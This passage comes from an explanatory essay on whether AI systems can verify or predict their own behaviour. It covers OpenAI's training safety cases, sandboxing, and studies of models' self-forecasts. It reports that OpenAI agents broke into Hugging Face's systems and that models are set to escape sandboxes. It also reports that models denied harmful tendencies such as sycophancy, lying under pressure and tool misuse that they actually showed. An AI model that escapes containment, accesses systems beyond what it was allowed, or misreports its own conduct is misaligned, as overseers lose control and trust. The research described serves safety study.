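| 5 | 1, 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | no |

The agent knows in advance that the rule selects some of the three digits and gives "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. Under any such rule, the answers for 3 and 5 determine the answer for 6, so the agent learned nothing from the third question. If it had asked about 1 instead, it would have known the rule and could have answered correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

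Lu proves that this works for any number of digits. If r independent facts determine the rule, r questions are enough. No method that avoids chance can always succeed with fewer, because fewer than r yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish all 2ʳ possible rules. The agent may keep rewriting the routine that chooses its questions, because a fixed check blocks any question that earlier answers already settle. If the routine fails to suggest a useful question, the check picks one from a list supplied by the designers. Like the overdraft check, this protects a guarantee without restricting how the rest of the program changes.

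The designers must know the family of possible rules beforehand. Lu proves that no program can take any family that a program can describe and work out which questions are sufficient for it. For example, a feature of the number n could be 1 if a program M has halted within n steps, and 0 otherwise. If M never halts, the feature is always 0 and the agent has nothing to ask, but if M halts, the agent needs to ask one question. A program that could always tell which case applies would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

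When the designers don't have this knowledge, they can test the agent on random questions, which supports a weaker conclusion. Lu compared the two approaches on simulated rules with 8, 12 or 16 digits. Some inputs could be any combination of digits, and the rest came from a common group containing a quarter of the combinations. The rates below are the percentages of 600 trials in which each method removed the teacher:

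| Inputs that could be any combination | Statistical test | Random questions until the rule is settled | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 10% | 88.00% | 76.00% | 100.00% |
| 1% | 90.67% | 4.83% | 100.00% |

To pass the statistical test, an agent had to answer 252 new questions without a mistake, and it could try up to eight times. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has a 0.98²⁵², or about 0.6%, chance of passing a single test, so its chance of passing within eight attempts is below 5%. In these trials, no agent that passed had an error rate above 2%.

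The last row shows the difference between being usually right and being certainly right. When unusual inputs were rare, random questions seldom settled the rule before the agent reached its question limit. Most agents still passed the statistical test, with an average error rate of about 0.3%. That error rate may be good enough for a budget program if a mistake means a late payment, but not if it empties the account. The statistical test used an average of 953 answers, including those used for learning, compared with 12 for the chosen questions.

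A method that needed fewer resources removed the teacher once the agent's predictions stopped changing, but it was much less safe. When 10% of inputs could be any combination, it left the agent with an error rate above 2% in about a third of the trials.

In a second experiment, an agent revised the order of its questions and kept any change that improved its score on a sample of inputs. At first, the accepted changes did not increase the true share of inputs whose answers were settled. After the common group of inputs changed, the revisions helped, but a simple fixed method did better with less computation. Lu doesn't claim that these small simulations predict how real AI agents will behave.

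### What laboratories rely on

Nobody knows of a family of rules or a complete set of axioms that describes how a large language model behaves. Some developers have turned to safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

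OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Although the training program changes the model, rather than the model changing itself, the designers face a similar problem to the trustees. They have to decide whether to produce the next version based on evidence about the current one.

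OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any such training of its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), a report by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that may invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to begin pausing all the affected training.

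Under these rules, the final gate is a group of people, so Moser and colleagues' theorems about automatic gates do not directly apply. The dissenting report and the vetoes make it more likely that someone will notice a mistake, but the argument is still not a proof. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

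OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI writes that during research it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

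Like the overdraft check, a sandbox can limit the damage however training changes the model. But it is a much larger program, and a proof that it works would have to describe the computers and networks correctly, as the hardware axioms of a Gödel machine must. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes. These trials can reveal flaws that the designers missed, but a failed attempt does not prove that a more capable model would fail too.

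## How well do language models predict their own behaviour?

Designers can also ask an AI system what it would do, which takes much less work than trying to break its sandbox or prove something about it. Since 2024, researchers have asked language models such questions and compared the answers with what the models do. Models can forecast some details of their short responses, especially after training. They are much worse at describing their general tendencies, and they usually overestimate their abilities.

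### Predicting the next answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) showed models a prompt and asked them to predict something about their own response to it. A typical question asked for the response's second character. They then sent the same prompt in a separate conversation and compared the actual response with the prediction.

GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 32.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and its accuracy rose to 49.4%.

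To test whether any model could learn to make such forecasts from the same examples, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on Llama 70B's behaviour. Llama predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted them with 31.8% accuracy. Binder and colleagues concluded that Llama has privileged access to itself, meaning that it can use information about itself that is not available from its behaviour alone.

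In another test, researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training and asked it to predict its own behaviour again. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the model was not just repeating what it had learned about its earlier responses.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. While computing the forecast, a model may work out what it would answer and then identify the second character of that answer, without writing the answer down. The budget program does something similar when it runs its ranking routine at nine o'clock to predict what it will pay at noon.

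The training didn't help with long outputs. It also gave the models no advantage over other models in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### Does a model have an advantage in predicting itself?

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues compared very different models. So GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models differ, rather than because GPT-4o lacks access to Llama's internal states.

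One experiment tested 21 models without any extra training. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can compare these probabilities with the model's answers to questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected, given that every model is most similar to itself. Later work by Song and colleagues, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews, tested whether models could identify their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. The models identified their own temperature no better than that of other models.

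Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report the opposite result, also for models with no extra training. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 Fast. One task, with 200 prompts, was to predict a particular word among the first ten words of the response. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% to 60.4%. Across all tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the comparison does not rule out Song and colleagues' explanation, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model.

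Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one example, they added a short misleading statement to a school maths problem. This changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Given both versions of the problem, each model predicted that the edit would not change its answer.

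Plain accuracy can be misleading in tests like this. A model that changes its answer on only 5% of problems can score 95% by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much each model improved on the best fixed guess. Most of the models improved on it to some extent, but the more capable ones were not always better at predicting their own behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three smaller models with rewards for correct forecasts, and all three improved. But Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself. In another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model had an advantage in predicting itself. They conclude that a forecaster's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behaviour is its own.

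Other researchers have tried to test access to internal states more directly. In one experiment, a model has to classify sentences by a label that the researchers computed from its own activations, the numbers it calculates while reading. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a simple classifier can often predict the label from only the initial encoding of the words, at least as well as Llama-3.1-8B does. When Singh and colleagues redefined the label so that it no longer depended on the meaning of the sentence, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

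Singh and colleagues also question whether privileged access would show that a model monitors its own workings. A model uses its internal activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but this is not taken as evidence that it examines them. By the same reasoning, the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues propose would require access to the model's own workings, but not a separate ability to monitor them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, takes a similar view. He accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but attributes this to a model's access to the concepts it has learned rather than to awareness of how it processes them.

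For someone who only wants accurate forecasts, it matters that the advantage appears on some tasks and disappears on others, but not whether the model makes its forecasts by simulation or by self-monitoring.

### Describing general tendencies

A correct description of how a model tends to behave is more useful to a designer than a forecast of one response. Models can correctly describe some tendencies that researchers have trained into them. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way, for example by choosing risky options, without ever describing the behaviour, and the models could then describe it correctly. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is enough to produce this effect, and that the effect was specific to the kind of behaviour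 trained.

Singh and colleagues describe a more quantitative test by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices for 100 hypothetical agents, using randomly generated weights for each feature of an option. They then asked the models how much each feature counted. In the two models tested, the answers correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on facts about themselves stored during training rather than observing their own decisions.

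Tendencies that nobody deliberately trained into a model are harder for it to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' forecasts with their behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. It covered nine models, counted as 12 because three were tested with reasoning both on and off. The sycophancy evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, which was wrong and gave no information about which subjects were worse.

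The table shows how well various forecasts correlated with the measured behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations:

| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given a record of its behaviour in similar cases | 0.19 |
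| Claude Sonnet 4's answer about the model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself were no more accurate than its answers about AI agents in general. The figure of 0.35 is partly an effect of averaging several models' answers, which tends to cancel out their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's individual answers with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated only slightly better with the model's own behaviour (0.27) than with that of other models (0.25), so they contained little information specific to the model that gave them.

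Similarity between the models does not explain this, because on some evaluations nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. The largest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

On evaluations of harmful behaviour, asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did lower the rates they predicted, by about 15 percentage points. A model saying it would not do something harmful is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

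Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, and the results help to explain why the studies disagree. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting details of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general behaviour and its actual behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed much the same pattern. Models can therefore learn to predict their next response without learning how they tend to behave, so a high score on predicting single responses is not a reason to trust a model's description of its general behaviour.

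### Forecasting success

An agent deciding whether to attempt a task needs to know how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve. More capable Claude models were better at this, while the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

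In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine tasks. A model gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and it could decline any task. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every task would earn nothing on average, and one that predicted its successes perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 saw its earlier failures but stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the offers and earned more, even though it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. Most of the models' decisions made sense given their estimates of success, so the losses came from inaccurate estimates.

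Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success again after every step of 500 longer software tasks. Only four got significantly better at telling success from failure by the end, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found that agents overestimate their success on tasks with many steps.

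### Three proposed bottlenecks

Zhang and colleagues, who built a self-improving program from Kleene's recursion theorem, also reviewed the experiments on language models and concluded that current models have only "quasi-introspection", or fragmentary and approximate self-knowledge. They describe models as partly aware of their abilities, weak at simulating themselves and unreliable at finding their own errors. They also report that models' attempts to improve themselves stop helping after a few rounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

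Zhang and colleagues propose three structural causes, which are supported by different kinds of evidence. The first is that a model lacks complete access to itself. There is no established evidence that models in use can read or control their own weights, which are far too large to fit into the text a model can process at once. This is an observation, but it is a conjecture that the lack of access prevents a model from predicting itself. A model doesn't need to read its weights to forecast its next answer, because it already uses them to compute the forecast. Access would matter more if the model had to predict the effects of changing its weights.

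The second proposed cause is that a model computes each word in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one such pass, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits of a fixed depth. Computer scientists expect, but have not proved, that many step-by-step calculations lie outside this class. A model can partly avoid the limit by writing out its reasoning, which lets it make many passes. The theorem does not measure how well models predict themselves. Zhang and colleagues also cite, as suggestive evidence only, a preliminary study by Bae in which models contradicted themselves more often on prompts like "this sentence is false".

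Third, a model's statements about itself may not come from its internal state. When a model writes that it is uncertain, it may be repeating what people write in similar situations. Experiments by Song and colleagues support this, because they found no advantage for a model over its peers, but they do not show where the statements come from instead. Zhang and colleagues say that their overall conclusion is an assessment of how current models are built and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

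### Too little computation or too little knowledge?

In most of these experiments, a model makes its prediction in one conversation and acts in another. It cannot react to the prediction as the contrary agent does, so the diagonal argument does not explain the errors.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour comes closer to self-reference, because the training also changes that behaviour. The model may therefore learn to describe what it used to do. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, and it resembles the published wheat forecast that changes the price. In their experiments, Gemma-4-31B's behaviour changed so little that its descriptions nearly matched its new behaviour after one round of training. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed more, and its descriptions partly matched its old behaviour. The problem affects this method of teaching self-knowledge, but it doesn't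 explain the errors of models that have had no such training.

The lack of a general shortcut is a more plausible cause. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it makes a decision. If it has to forecast that decision immediately, it has far less computation for the forecast than for the decision. This would fit the failure Binder and colleagues found on long outputs. It may also have lowered the scores in Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations of long tasks, where the models saw only the opening situation.

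However, the theorem about shortcuts covers methods that must work for every program, and a model's reasoning often changes the outcome less than its length suggests. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that forecasts world events. On 67% of the questions, its immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a simple classifier trained on GPT-OSS-20B's activations could often predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that such classifiers could predict after only a few words of reasoning whether the final answer would be correct.

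Naphade and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could forecast the outcome of its own long reasoning on 196 ethical dilemmas. They compared its choices after reasoning with its immediate choices and with its immediate forecasts of what it would choose after reasoning. The forecasts were much closer to the later choices than the immediate choices were. They take this to show that the model has access to its eventual decision. But their measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the forecasts could also have scored better just because being asked to forecast made the model less certain.

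Many of the errors occur where little computation is needed. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model has to predict whether it will keep an answer after one objection, which involves no long reasoning. Other models' average behaviour predicts a model quite well, at 0.53, and takes almost no computation once somebody has the data. A model's own forecast is so much worse because the model lacks that data, and the lack of a general shortcut can't explain the difference.

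Language models may predict their own behaviour poorly because they learn little about themselves in training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Most of that text also predates the model, so it can't describe how this particular one behaves. Overconfidence fits this explanation better than a lack of time to work out the answer, which should make a forecaster unsure but gives it no reason to err mostly on the optimistic side.

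Ordinary ignorance is therefore the better explanation for most of the errors measured so far, while a shortage of computation probably contributes on long tasks. Experiments could separate the two causes more clearly:

| Experiment | Expected result if computation is lacking | Expected result if knowledge is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model think for longer before it forecasts | Accuracy rises as the thinking approaches the length of the task | Accuracy changes little |
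| Give it more records of its own behaviour, but no more time | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy rises |
| Lengthen the reasoning a task needs, but keep the subject the same | Errors increase | Errors stay about the same |

Blandfort and Pawar have done part of the first two. Switching reasoning on hardly improved models' descriptions of themselves. With the exact test questions, two of the three largest models forecast better, but their answers about AI agents in general improved too. Giving models a record of their behaviour raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. Both results suggest a lack of knowledge, but the study used only a low reasoning setting, and reasoning also changed the behaviour the models had to predict.

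A model might also have the information but fail to report it. On one evaluation of harmful behaviour, models denied behaving this way themselves but gave varied and partly accurate answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar propose two tests for this. A model could write its answer to each question before forecasting, which would show whether it can simulate itself but normally doesn't. Researchers could also train a classifier on the model's activations to predict its measured behaviour. If the classifier succeeds where the model's own forecast fails, the model has the information but isn't using it. David's classifiers and those for GPT-OSS-20B worked on models that were already doing the task, so they still need to be tested on models answering questions about themselves.
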